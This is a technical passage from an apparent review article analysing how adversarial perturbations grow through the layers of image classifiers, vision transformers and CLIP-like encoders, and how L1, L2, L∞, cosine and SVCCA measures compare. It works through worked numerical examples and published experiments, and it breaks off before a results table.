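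"The same size" has to be defined carefully, for the same reasons that attacks were hard to compare. Noise drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ stays within the same L∞ limit as the attack, but its L2 length is 58% of that of an attack at a corner of the box. For a corner attack, keeping the size of every change and randomising the signs solves this. Apart from clipping, the noise then matches the attack in L1, L2 and L∞, and any difference in the features comes from direction alone.

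### Ten checkpoints in a ResNet-18

Steinberg and Munro's experiment is the most direct measurement of normalised displacement by layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.67% accuracy, attacked the 9,267 test images it classified correctly, and recorded the features at ten checkpoints. Checkpoint 1 is the image, checkpoints 2 to 6 follow successive groups of convolutional layers, and checkpoint 7 holds the 512 pre-logits. The last three have ten values each. Checkpoint 8 holds the logits, checkpoint 9 presumably the softmax probabilities, and checkpoint 10 a vector with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere.

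To compute the divisor $N_i$, Steinberg and Munro averaged the distance over all 42,934,011 pairs of the 9,267 original images. They did this separately for Euclidean (L2) and cosine distance. The two measures gave similar curves, although the Euclidean values were higher on average. They ran three attacks and, for each one, measured only the images on which it succeeded.

| Attack | Setting | Success rate | Images measured | Where displacement rises |
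|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step, L∞ budget 3/255 | 83.20% | 7,710 | jump from checkpoint 8 to 9 |
| BIM | ten steps of 1/255, L∞ budget 3/255 | 99.71% | 9,240 | smoothest rise |
| Carlini–Wagner | small L2 perturbation, up to 1,000 iterations | 100% | 9,267 | jump from checkpoint 9 to 10 |

BIM is the closest of the three to PGD.

In all three attacks the average displacement mostly grew with depth. Steinberg and Munro plot the distributions without listing the averages, but we can calculate both ends of the Euclidean curve for FGSM and BIM. A change of 3/255 to every value has an L2 length of 0.65, so the normalised displacement at checkpoint 1 is at most about 0.03. At checkpoint 10, every successful attack replaces one class label with another, and any two different labels are the same distance apart. About a tenth of random pairs share a class and have a distance of zero, so the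 average distance between random pairs is about 0.9 times the distance between different labels, and the normalised displacement is about $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. Displacement therefore grows more than thirtyfold between the image and the label, but checkpoint 10 can't be used to compare the attacks because the value is the same for every successful attack.

#### The dip at the logits

Checkpoint 8 is the exception to the trend, with a lower average displacement than checkpoint 7. Steinberg and Munro note that checkpoint 8 follows a purely linear step, while most of the earlier ones follow a convolution and a ReLU, but they don't explain why a linear step should reduce displacement.

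The normalised displacement may fall at the final layer because that layer discards a larger share of the attack's displacement than of the ordinary difference between images. The layer maps 512 numbers to ten, so it discards any movement at right angles to all ten class weight vectors. Training pushes images of different classes apart in the directions the layer keeps, and nine in ten pairs of images come from different classes. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on Steinberg and Munro's network.

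#### Why the Carlini–Wagner attack moved the features least

The Carlini–Wagner attack moved the intermediate features least, even though it changed the model's prediction every time. It searches for a perturbation just large enough to change the prediction, so the resulting image lies near the decision boundary, where the model gives the old and new classes roughly equal probabilities. These probabilities have moved only about halfway to those of an image the model confidently assigns to another class, but the predicted label has changed completely. That would explain the jump between checkpoints 9 and 10.

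The attacks' budgets were not matched, so this ranking does not show that one kind of attack disturbs features less than another at equal size. Steinberg and Munro rounded the FGSM and BIM images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, but left the Carlini–Wagner images unrounded because rounding would have essentially undone the attack. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, so most of the Carlini–Wagner changes must have been that small, while the FGSM and BIM changes were up to three levels.

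Measuring only successful attacks also makes FGSM seem to move features further than it does, because it failed on 17% of the images, and those are probably the ones whose features moved least. BIM and Carlini–Wagner failed on almost none. The experiment covers one network on one data set and has no random-noise control, so by itself it can't show whether the growth is specific to attacks.

### Why the displacement grows

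Suppose Goodfellow and colleagues' single unit, $w \cdot x$, has 3,072 weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, one for each value of a CIFAR-10 image. If every pixel value changes by 0.03, how far the unit's output moves depends heavily on which values go up and which go down.

Changes with random signs typically move the output by about $0.0003 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$, while changes whose signs match the weights move it by $0.0003 \times 3072 \approx 0.92$. The two perturbations have identical L1, L2 and L∞ sizes, but the second moves the output about 55 times as far.

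If the signs of the weights are random, the unit's outputs for two unrelated images typically differ by about $0.01 \times 19.6 = 0.196$, which gives a scale for normalising the growth.

| Perturbation of 0.03 per value | L2 distance in pixels | Normalised | Change in the unit | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1.66 | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.085 |
| Signs matching the weights | 1.66 | 0.085 | 0.92 | 4.7 |

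Relative to the ordinary differences between images, random noise is as large after the unit as before it. Only the matched perturbation has grown.

Real networks can't do this in one step. A unit in the first layer of a typical convolutional network takes its input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values, so a perturbation whose signs match the unit's weights changes its output by at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$ times as much as random signs typically do. The patches of neighbouring units overlap, and different units require different signs for the same pixel, so one perturbation can't match them all. Units in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image and can add up many more small contributions, which is one reason to expect the displacement to build up with depth.

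#### From one unit to a whole layer

For small changes, a layer acts on a displacement like a matrix. Its Jacobian $J$ lists how fast each output changes with each input, and $\Delta h_{\text{out}} \approx J\,\Delta h_{\text{in}}$. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches by definite factors, the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. A displacement along the first direction grows by $\sigma_1$. A displacement in a random direction among $n$ inputs grows by a root-mean-square factor of

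$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}{n}}.$$

A layer can shrink random noise and still amplify an attack. For example, if a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction fivefold and halves the other 99, it shrinks random noise to 0.71 of its length but makes a displacement along the stretched direction five times as long.

An attacker can account for all the layers at once by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of all the layers' transposed Jacobians applied to the gradient at the output. It points in the input direction that increases the loss fastest. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow this direction as it changes, for instance when ReLU units switch on or off.

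#### Why a Lipschitz constant overstates the typical case

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the smallest number $K$ such that any two inputs a distance $r$ apart give outputs at most $Kr$ apart. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a perturbation. In the single-unit example, $K$ is the L2 length of the weights, 0.55, so a perturbation of length 1.66 can change the output by at most 0.92. The perturbation with matching signs reaches this limit exactly, while random signs reach 1/55 of it.

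Even an attack usually moves the features after several layers less than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants allows. One reason is that the directions one layer stretches most are generally not the ones the next layer stretches most. Suppose that one layer stretches the first of two coordinates by a factor of 5 and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so the product is 25, but together they stretch every displacement by a factor of 2.5. The bound is also loose because a Lipschitz constant must hold for every possible input, including images that activate far more ReLU units than the one under attack.

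Measurements can still give a lower bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant. Yun and colleagues note that a displacement can never grow across a layer by a factor larger than this constant, so the constant must be at least as large as any growth observed.

### Do attacks really grow faster than noise?

In every comparison on convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations grow more than random noise as they pass through the layers. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) best isolates the effect of direction, because it scales uniform noise to the same magnitude as an FGSM perturbation that fools the model. The model is a residual network, which adds each block's output to that block's input, and its blocks are grouped into three stages. In the first two stages, both perturbations mostly grew, but the adversarial one grew faster. In the third, the noise shrank while the adversarial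 perturbation grew sharply towards the end.

That rise came in a part of the network where few singular values exceed 1, so any perturbation could grow in only a few directions. The adversarial perturbation must have had a sizeable component along some of them. This matches the pattern in the layer with 100 inputs. However, FGSM is a one-step attack, and PGD might produce a different curve.

Liao and colleagues compared adversarial images with images with added Gaussian noise on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They made the adversarial images with a four-step version of FGSM against three networks at once, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and averaged the results over 30 images. The attack caused a much larger relative change in the top layer's features than the noise did. They don't state the size of the noise, which weakens the comparison.

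Liao and colleagues got better evidence from a denoiser, a network they trained to clean adversarial images by restoring the original pixels. On a test set of attacks at the same budget, it cut the L1 distance to the originals by 62%, but the classifier's accuracy on the cleaned images was 13.8%, no better than the 14.4% without cleaning. The small perturbation left in the cleaned images grew from layer to layer in the classifier until, at the top, it was close to that of the uncleaned images.

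They then trained a second denoiser to restore the original logits instead of the pixels. Its images were further from the originals in pixels than the adversarial images were, but their displacement at the final layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The adversarial images therefore produced a much larger feature displacement in the same classifier, despite a smaller pixel change. The direction of the change seems to be the only plausible explanation.

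In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019), a regularly trained model's response to an attack increased layer by layer. Its response to Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again, possibly because early layers detect fine detail, which noise has a lot of. The response to the attack grew more slowly across the layers of an adversarially trained model.

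*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise that had the same statistical properties. The attack disturbed VGG-16, an older convolutional network, more than the noise did, with larger deviations in deeper layers. The curves were very similar when the attack had a quarter, twice or four times its original strength. If the layers acted as fixed matrices, the strongest attack would move the features sixteen times as far as the weakest. The Jacobian account therefore explains which way a small displacement starts to grow, but it can't predict the final size of a large one.

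#### Gradual growth or a few jumps?

Yun and colleagues measured how much the change in an image's features grew from each stage of a network to the next, in four convolutional networks on each of three data sets. For each step, they set a threshold three standard deviations above the average growth under harmless changes to the image (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). Only 3.6% of the harmless changes exceeded the threshold at any step, compared with 87.5% of the attacks. The share was 99.9% for PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 76% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because the threshold pools noise with crops and flips, it is a looser control than noise of matched size, but the pooling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

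Yun and colleagues also argue that the growth happens in a few large jumps. On average, the largest single step accounted for 70% of the sum of the growth factors over all steps. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the figure was 90%, and the largest step was most often the one from the pre-logits to the logits.

That seems to contradict Steinberg and Munro, who found that displacement falls at the same step in the same type of network on the same data set. But the two papers scale displacement differently. Yun and colleagues divide the squared displacement by the number of activations, which drops from 512 to ten at the final layer. Their measure would therefore grow by a factor of 51 even if the features moved the same L2 distance before and after that layer. The final layer may also spread all images further apart, and dividing by the number of activations doesn't correct for that.

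Rescaling a layer affects attacks and harmless changes alike, so it largely leaves the comparison between them intact. It can still change which step is largest and that step's share of the total growth, and Yun and colleagues report that share only for attacks. They have strong evidence that attacks grow abnormally fast at one or more steps, but weaker evidence that most of the growth happens at a single step.

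### Vision transformers

All the measurements so far come from convolutional networks, some with designs that were already old at the time of the experiments. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and mixes information between the vectors over a series of layers. In many of these models, an extra vector called the CLS token collects information from the patches and feeds the classification layer.

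*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 pairs of original and attacked ImageNet images at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B, a vision transformer. The cosine similarity between the two images' CLS tokens stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11. The patch vectors followed a similar pattern. In the first three layers, at least 80% of them had a similarity above 0.8 to their originals.

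The growth was uneven within each layer. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately, diverged early, and the outputs of the attention blocks, which mix the patches, diverged strongly in the last layers. The sums that each layer passes to the next stayed closer to the originals. Each sum contains the layer's input as well as the new output, so a disturbance in one block changes the sum's angle less.

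So displacement grows with depth in this transformer, as it does in convolutional networks. But Islam and colleagues used an attack designed to produce a large displacement in the last layer, by moving the final CLS token towards that of another image. An attack on the loss, such as PGD, might distribute the growth differently across layers. They also had no noise control and did not divide the displacements by the distance between unrelated images. It remains unclear whether transformers amplify PGD perturbations more or less than convolutional networks do.

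### Which directions do attacks use?

The Jacobian account says that attacks find directions that the network amplifies, but not why a trained network should have such directions. Stevinson and colleagues trace some of them to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The layer stores each concept $i$ as a direction $v_i$, and with more directions than dimensions they can't all be at right angles. If concept $i$ is active to degree $a_i$ and the directions have length 1, reading off concept $j$ gives

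$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small on ordinary images because few concepts are active at once. An attacker can activate combinations of concepts that never occur in photographs, so that many small overlaps add up, much as the pixel changes with matching signs did.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on a small linear network whose hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix of the first layer, the L2 perturbation that best raises class $k$ over class $j$ points along $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, compared with zero for random directions. This is unsurprising because, in a linear network, this direction is the gradient of the gap between the two logits.

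When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. The input values determine the correct class in this artificial task, so a perturbation can change it. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classification layer. In one of these models, an attack meant to change the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". For each attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$, they computed how strongly the perturbation pushes every other class $c$, and compared this with the overlap $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ between the class weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions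 and 0.16 when it had ten.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights commonly used in training, can have a similar effect without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They interpret the lower correlations as a sign of weaker interference, but the earlier layers could also contribute. Let $J$ now be the Jacobian from the pixels to the pre-logits. To first order, the best L2 attack is proportional to $J^\top(w_t - w_s)$, and it changes the logit of class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top J J^\top (w_t - w_s)$. The class weights alone predict these changes well only if $J J^\top$ stretches all the relevant directions about equally. With more dimensions, the stretching can be more unequal, which would lower the correlation even if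 the interference stayed the same.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and that other causes may dominate in networks with spare capacity. Their main measurements are of the classification layer, where the class directions are the rows of the weight matrix. In the intermediate layers, where much of the displacement builds up, researchers would first have to find the directions the network uses to represent concepts.

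## Do L1, L2, L∞ and cosine distance agree about features?

Steinberg and Munro's displacement curves had much the same shape in L2 as in cosine distance, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose a layer has only two units, and its features for the original image are $u = (3, 4)$. One attack changes them to $(6, 8)$, and another to $(4, 3)$.

| Attacked features | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Cosine distance |
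|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.04 |

Doubling both activations in (3, 4) gives (6, 8), and swapping them gives (4, 3). In all three norms, doubling is at least three and a half times as large a change as swapping. Cosine distance ranks swapping as the larger change, because it turns the vector by 16° while keeping its length at 5, and doubling doesn't change the vector's direction.

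### Length and angle

L2 distance combines these two kinds of change. For any vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert_2^2 = \left(\lVert u \rVert_2 - \lVert v \rVert_2\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert u \rVert_2 \lVert v \rVert_2\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

Expanding the left side gives $\lVert u \rVert_2^2 + \lVert v \rVert_2^2 - 2\lVert u \rVert_2\lVert v \rVert_2\cos\theta$, and adding and subtracting $2\lVert u \rVert_2\lVert v \rVert_2$ then gives the right side. The first term on the right is the squared change in length. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (6, 8) the terms are 25 and 0, and for (4, 3) they are 0 and $2 \times 5 \times 5 \times 0.04 = 2$.

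An L2 distance alone therefore doesn't show whether the feature vector grew longer or rotated. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a study of language models, constructs pairs of changes with equal L2 size, one a pure rescaling and the other a pure rotation. For an activation vector of length 20, typical of the layers in that study, an L2 displacement of 5 could be a 25% increase in length, with a cosine distance of 0, or a 14° rotation, with a cosine distance of 0.03.

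A large rotation guarantees a large L2 displacement. If the features turn by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90°, they must move at least $\lVert u \rVert_2 \sin\theta$, however their length changes, because that is the distance from $u$ to the nearest point in the new direction. The converse is false, because features can move any L2 distance without turning.

### What each measure picks up

In a simplified example, a layer has 512 units, the same number as the pre-logits of a ResNet-18, and every unit has an activation of 1 on the original image.

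| Change to the features | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit rises by 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.023 |
| Every unit rises by 0.1 | 51.2 | 2.26 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Half the units rise by 0.1, half fall by 0.1 | 51.2 | 2.26 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

As with pixels, L∞ reflects a jump in a single unit, L1 reflects many small shifts, and L2 reflects the overall movement. Only cosine distance separates the last two rows, because it increases when the proportions between activations change but not when all activations rise by the same factor.

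L1 and L∞ also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of a two-unit layer by 45°, a displacement of (5, 0) becomes (3.54, 3.54). Its L1 size rises from 5 to 7.07 and its L∞ size falls from 5 to 3.54, while L2 and cosine distance stay the same. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, include invariance to rotation among five properties they want from any measure of how far a perturbation moves an embedding, the vector a model outputs to represent an image. L1 and L∞ lack this property, but they make more sense at a ReLU layer, where the axes are not arbitrary because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

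Features after a ReLU are never negative, so the dot product of two feature vectors can't be negative either, and their cosine distance lies between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 2. It reaches 1 only if no unit is active for both images.

Unrelated images usually share some active units, so the cosine distance between their features is usually below 1. If the units were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with negative values set to zero, two unrelated feature vectors would have a cosine of about $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ and a distance of about 0.68. At such a layer, an attack with a cosine distance of 0.68 would move the features as far as replacing the image with an unrelated one.

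### Why normalised L2 exceeds normalised cosine

Steinberg and Munro found that average normalised displacement was higher in L2 than in cosine distance at every checkpoint but the last. They tentatively suggest that this may be because vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length have a positive L2 distance and a cosine distance of zero. They add that a slight change of direction gives a small cosine distance but can give a large L2 distance.

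Changes in length may well contribute, but the gap would appear without them. For vectors of length 1, the identity reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v \rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose an attack moves the features an L2 distance $d$ and unrelated images are all a distance $D$ apart. The normalised L2 displacement is $d/D$, and the normalised cosine displacement is $(d^2/2)/(D^2/2) = (d/D)^2$. A normalised value of 0.3 in L2 becomes 0.09 in cosine distance, and any value below 1 shrinks in the same way. In practice, the distances between unrelated images vary. This lowers the cosine value a little more, because the average of the squared distances is larger than the square of the average distance.

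The squaring matters most in the early layers, where displacements are small. For Steinberg and Munro's FGSM attack, it lowers the starting value from about 0.03 to 0.001 but leaves the final value the same, so a roughly thirtyfold growth in L2 between the image and the label becomes a thousandfold growth in cosine distance. The cosine curve alone therefore exaggerates how much the network amplifies the attack.

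Normalising the square root of cosine distance, rather than cosine distance itself, could separate the two explanations. For unit vectors, this square root is proportional to L2 distance, so using it would remove the effect of squaring. Most of any remaining gap would come from the vectors' lengths. Steinberg and Munro don't report this comparison.

Reporting angles also avoids the problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which measures how typing errors move a language model's activations, reports rotations in degrees for this reason. Rotations of 10° and 30° differ threefold in straight-line distance, but their cosine similarities, 0.985 and 0.866, both look high, and their cosine distances, 0.015 and 0.134, differ almost ninefold.

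Even for vectors of length 1, L2 and cosine distance can rank two models differently when the distances are averaged over many images. Liu and colleagues prove the square-root relation for unit-length embeddings, call the two measures equivalent, and leave out their L2 results. The measures are equivalent for any single pair of vectors, but not for averages. Suppose one model's embeddings move an L2 distance of 0.5 on each of two images, and another's move 0.1 on one and 0.8 on the other. The first model has the larger average L2 distance (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the larger average cosine distance (0.16 against 0.125).

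### How far PGD turns the pre-logits

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, measured the pre-logits of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, before and after several attacks. They averaged over 1,000 images and gave every attack an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and ten steps of 1. Three of the attacks were versions of PGD with different objectives:

- PGD-ML raises the loss for the class that the model originally gave the highest probability.
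- PGD-CW raises the largest rival logit relative to the logit of the original class.
- PGD-LL pushes the image towards the class that the model considered least likely.

The fourth attack, FDA, is their own. It disrupts the features at every layer directly instead of working through the model's output.

Alongside cosine distance, they report a rank distance. They rank the units by activation for the original image and again for the attacked one, then take the average shift in rank.

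| Network | Measure | PGD-CW | PGD-ML | PGD-LL | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Cosine distance | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-152 | Rank distance | 13.56 | 15.00 | 16.29 | 19.17 |
| Inception-V3 | Cosine distance | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-V3 | Rank distance | 14.97 | 16.11 | 17.38 | 19.01 |

On ResNet-152, the PGD attacks rotated the pre-logit vector by roughly 51° to 66° on average. An L∞ attack with this budget rotates the image vector by only about 3°, even if it changes every pixel value by the maximum. The 3° figure comes from CIFAR-10 images, but it depends on typical pixel values and not on the number of pixels, so it should be similar for ImageNet.

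It's harder to judge whether 0.37 to 0.60 is large for this layer. If its ReLU units were independent, the expected distance between unrelated vectors would be 0.68, and the attacks would have moved the features 54% to 88% of that distance. But real units are not independent, and the table doesn't give the distance between unrelated images. Ganeshan and colleagues also reconstructed images from the attacked features, and the reconstructions suggest that much of the original survives.

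Moving the features further did not make an attack more successful. Of the three PGD attacks in the table, PGD-CW moved the features least and PGD-LL moved them most. But in a separate test on ResNet-152 with half the budget, PGD-CW changed the model's prediction for 99.6% of images and PGD-LL for 88%. This is probably because PGD-LL aims for a class very unlike the original, which takes more movement and is harder to achieve.

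#### When cosine and rank disagree

Cosine distance and rank distance put the four attacks in the same order on ResNet-152, but on Inception-V3 the order of two attacks is reversed. PGD-ML moved the features further than PGD-LL in cosine distance (0.51 against 0.49) but less far in rank distance (16.11 against 17.38).

The most active units largely determine cosine distance because they contribute most to the dot product, while rank distance counts every unit equally. For example, if four units have activations (10, 3, 2, 1), an attack that changes them to (10, 1, 2, 3) produces a cosine distance of 0.035 and moves the units an average of one place in the ranking. An attack that changes them to (4, 3, 2, 1) produces a larger cosine distance, 0.077, but leaves the ranking unchanged.

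PGD-ML may therefore have changed Inception-V3's strongest activations more, while PGD-LL changed the weaker ones. But the cosine difference is only 0.02 and the table gives no margins of error, so the reversal might not appear in another set of images.

### Models that decide by angle

In an ordinary classifier, the length of the pre-logits $h$ has a limited effect. If the logits are $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, doubling $h$ doubles every logit, which makes the softmax probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the prediction. (If the final layer also adds a constant to each logit, doubling $h$ can change the prediction.) Once the prediction is wrong, PGD can raise the loss further by lengthening $h$. L2 distance includes that change in length, but cosine distance does not.

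Some models discard length altogether. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. As Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, describe, it classifies an image $x$ by comparing it with a text $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

$$s_i = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t_i)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2\,\lVert g(t_i) \rVert_2},$$

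where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. The class with the highest $s_i$ wins. The length of $f(x)$ cancels when we compare classes, so an attack can change the answer only by turning the embedding. For such a model, cosine distance measures the only kind of movement that matters, and L2 distance between unnormalised embeddings includes movement that has no effect.

#### Face recognition

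Many face-recognition systems also decide by angle, treating two photographs as the same person if the cosine distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.76 for the ArcFace encoder when allowing one false match in a thousand, and 0.62 when allowing one in 100,000. To stop ArcFace from matching an altered photograph with its original, an attacker must therefore turn the embedding by at least 76° or 68°, respectively. These thresholds give cosine distance a practical scale that it lacks when applied to the pre-logits of an ordinary classifier.

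Rosberg and colleagues also compared attacks that optimise cosine distance with attacks that optimise L2 distance. Their target was a system that anonymises faces by replacing them with synthetic ones, and they measured how often a recogniser could still match the result to the original person. When they attacked the system's own encoder, the match rate at the looser ArcFace threshold was 21.87% with the cosine objective and 21.69% with the L2 objective. They conclude that it helps slightly to use the same measure as the target model. A difference this small is weak evidence for that. If the embeddings have a fixed length, the identity implies that the rates should be nearly equal, because increasing one distance always increases the other.

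A threshold can hide how far an embedding has moved. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) used a momentum version of iterated FGSM to alter photographs so that face recognisers would not match them to their originals. The attack's success rate rose from 3.2% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 to 96.3% at 32/255. They then put the same altered photographs through a more realistic pipeline, which aligns and crops each face before recognition.

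This raised the average cosine similarity between the attacked and original embeddings by 0.028 to 0.037, nearly the same amount at all six budgets. But the drop in success rate varied eightfold and was largest at the middle budgets. When nearly all photographs are on one side of the threshold, a small rotation moves few of them across it, so the success rate is a poor measure of how far the embeddings moved.

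#### Cosine or L2 as the attacker's objective

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) run PGD on CLIP's image encoder to disrupt vision-language models, which answer questions about images by passing the encoder's features to a language model. Their attack changes each image within an L∞ limit of 2/255 or 4/255 to minimise the cosine similarity between its original and attacked features. They prefer cosine to L2 because an L2 objective may concentrate the change on a few dimensions that the language model barely uses.

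The definitions don't support that argument, because L2 distance treats all directions alike and so doesn't inherently favor concentrated changes. The difference is that an L2 objective rewards a change in the feature vector's length and a cosine objective doesn't.

Their analysis contains a better argument for cosine. They prove that if the layer connecting the encoder to the language model is linear and loses no information, an L2 change in the encoder's features produces at least a proportional L2 change in the language model's input. Turning the features by a large angle forces a large L2 change, so a successful cosine attack also produces the L2 change their proof requires.

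#### How far attacks turn CLIP and similar embeddings

An attack can greatly change a model's behaviour while turning the image embedding only slightly. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) alters images and prompts to make vision-language models write needlessly long answers. In its attacks on LLaVA-NeXT, the CLIP embeddings of the original and attacked images had cosine similarities of 0.962 to 0.978. These correspond to angles of 12° to 16°, or L2 distances of 0.21 to 0.28 between embeddings scaled to length 1.

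Random noise may turn CLIP embeddings about as far as the resource-exhaustion attack does. Xing and colleagues add random noise of up to 4/255 to an image and measure how far its embedding moves in L2, as a fraction of the embedding's length. PGD images moved unusually little under small noise, so Xing and colleagues treat an image as suspicious if the fraction is below 0.2, a cut-off they chose using clean images. This implies that clean embeddings usually move by more than 0.2. If their length stays about the same, that is a cosine distance of at least 0.02, close to the attack's 0.022 to 0.038. The comparison is rough, since the encoders and images may differ, but it suggests that the attack works because of the direction in which it moves the embedding, as the distance is fairly ordinary.

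Attacks can rotate the features of other encoders further. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compared five encoders on 15 pairs of original and adversarial images, using the vectors for individual image patches. The vectors from DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions, moved most, with a mean cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18 per image, or about 30° to 35°. With only 15 pairs, the ranking of encoders is uncertain.

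CLIP embeddings also move when the attacker targets a different model. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, attacked four ordinary classifiers and passed the resulting images to CLIP. For FGSM, the L2 distance between the average clean embedding and the average attacked embedding grew with the perturbation budget. Unrelated shifts would largely cancel in these averages, so many embeddings must move partly in the same direction. One detector scored each image only by its embedding's distance from where the embeddings of strongly attacked images tend to be. It ranked a PGD image as more suspicious than a clean one 89% of the time.

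Papers on targeted attacks against CLIP-like models usually report a different number, the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the text the attacker wants it to match. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, raised this similarity to as much as 0.49 with their main attack and 0.63 with 100 steps of PGD, at L∞ budgets of up to 64/255. The higher similarity produced no more evidence of the target in an independent classifier.

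An image's similarity to a target text before and after an attack gives only a minimum for how far its embedding moved. The angle between the original and attacked embeddings must be at least the difference between their angles to the target text. If the original image had a similarity of 0.2 to that text, an angle of 78°, then reaching 0.63, an angle of 51°, would require a rotation of at least 27°, which is a cosine distance of about 0.11. The actual rotation could be much larger, because the embedding may also have moved in directions that bring it no closer to the target.

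## Does the norm that limits the attack change how far features move?

Ganeshan and colleagues gave every attack the same L∞ budget, so their cosine distances can't show whether an attack limited in another norm would move the features more or less. Garaev and colleagues attacked their regular and adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers with both L2 and L∞ versions of PGD. They compared the features of the original and attacked images using SVCCA, a correlation that behaves quite differently from a distance, and concluded that L∞ attacks disturb features most.

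### What SVCCA measures

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis to compare the features of different layers and networks. To apply it to an attack, one takes a batch of images and goes through these steps:

1. Record the features of the original images in one table and those of the attacked images in another, with one row per image.
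2. In each table, keep the directions along which the features vary most from image to image, and drop the rest.
3. Find the weighted sum of original features and the weighted sum of attacked features that correlate most strongly across the batch. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. Average the correlations.

An average of 1 means that a single linear formula recovers the attacked features of all images from the original ones, in the directions kept. The features may still have moved. Suppose a layer has one unit, with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images. An attack that changes them to 11, 12, 13 and 14 moves each activation by 10, but the correlation is still 1. Another attack that changes them to 2, 1, 4 and 3 moves each activation by only 1, but the correlation falls to 0.6.

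SVCCA doesn't measure movement that all the images share. Krakover and colleagues found that attacked CLIP embeddings shift partly in a common direction, so SVCCA would miss that part of the shift. It also measures a whole batch, so it can't show how far any one image moved. But rescaling a layer doesn't affect SVCCA, which makes it safer than a raw distance for comparing models.

Low values are hard to interpret because even unrelated features correlate somewhat in a small batch. If we keep $k$ directions from each table and the batch has $n$ images, the squared correlations between two unrelated sets of features average about $k/(n-1)$. For 30 directions and 128 images, this average is 0.24, so correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 can arise by chance. Garaev and colleagues used batches of 128 but don't report how many directions they kept.

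### The L∞ attack disturbed the features more

The table gives the mean correlations for an L2 budget of 0.25 and an L∞ budget of 0.025. Lower values mean a greater disturbance.

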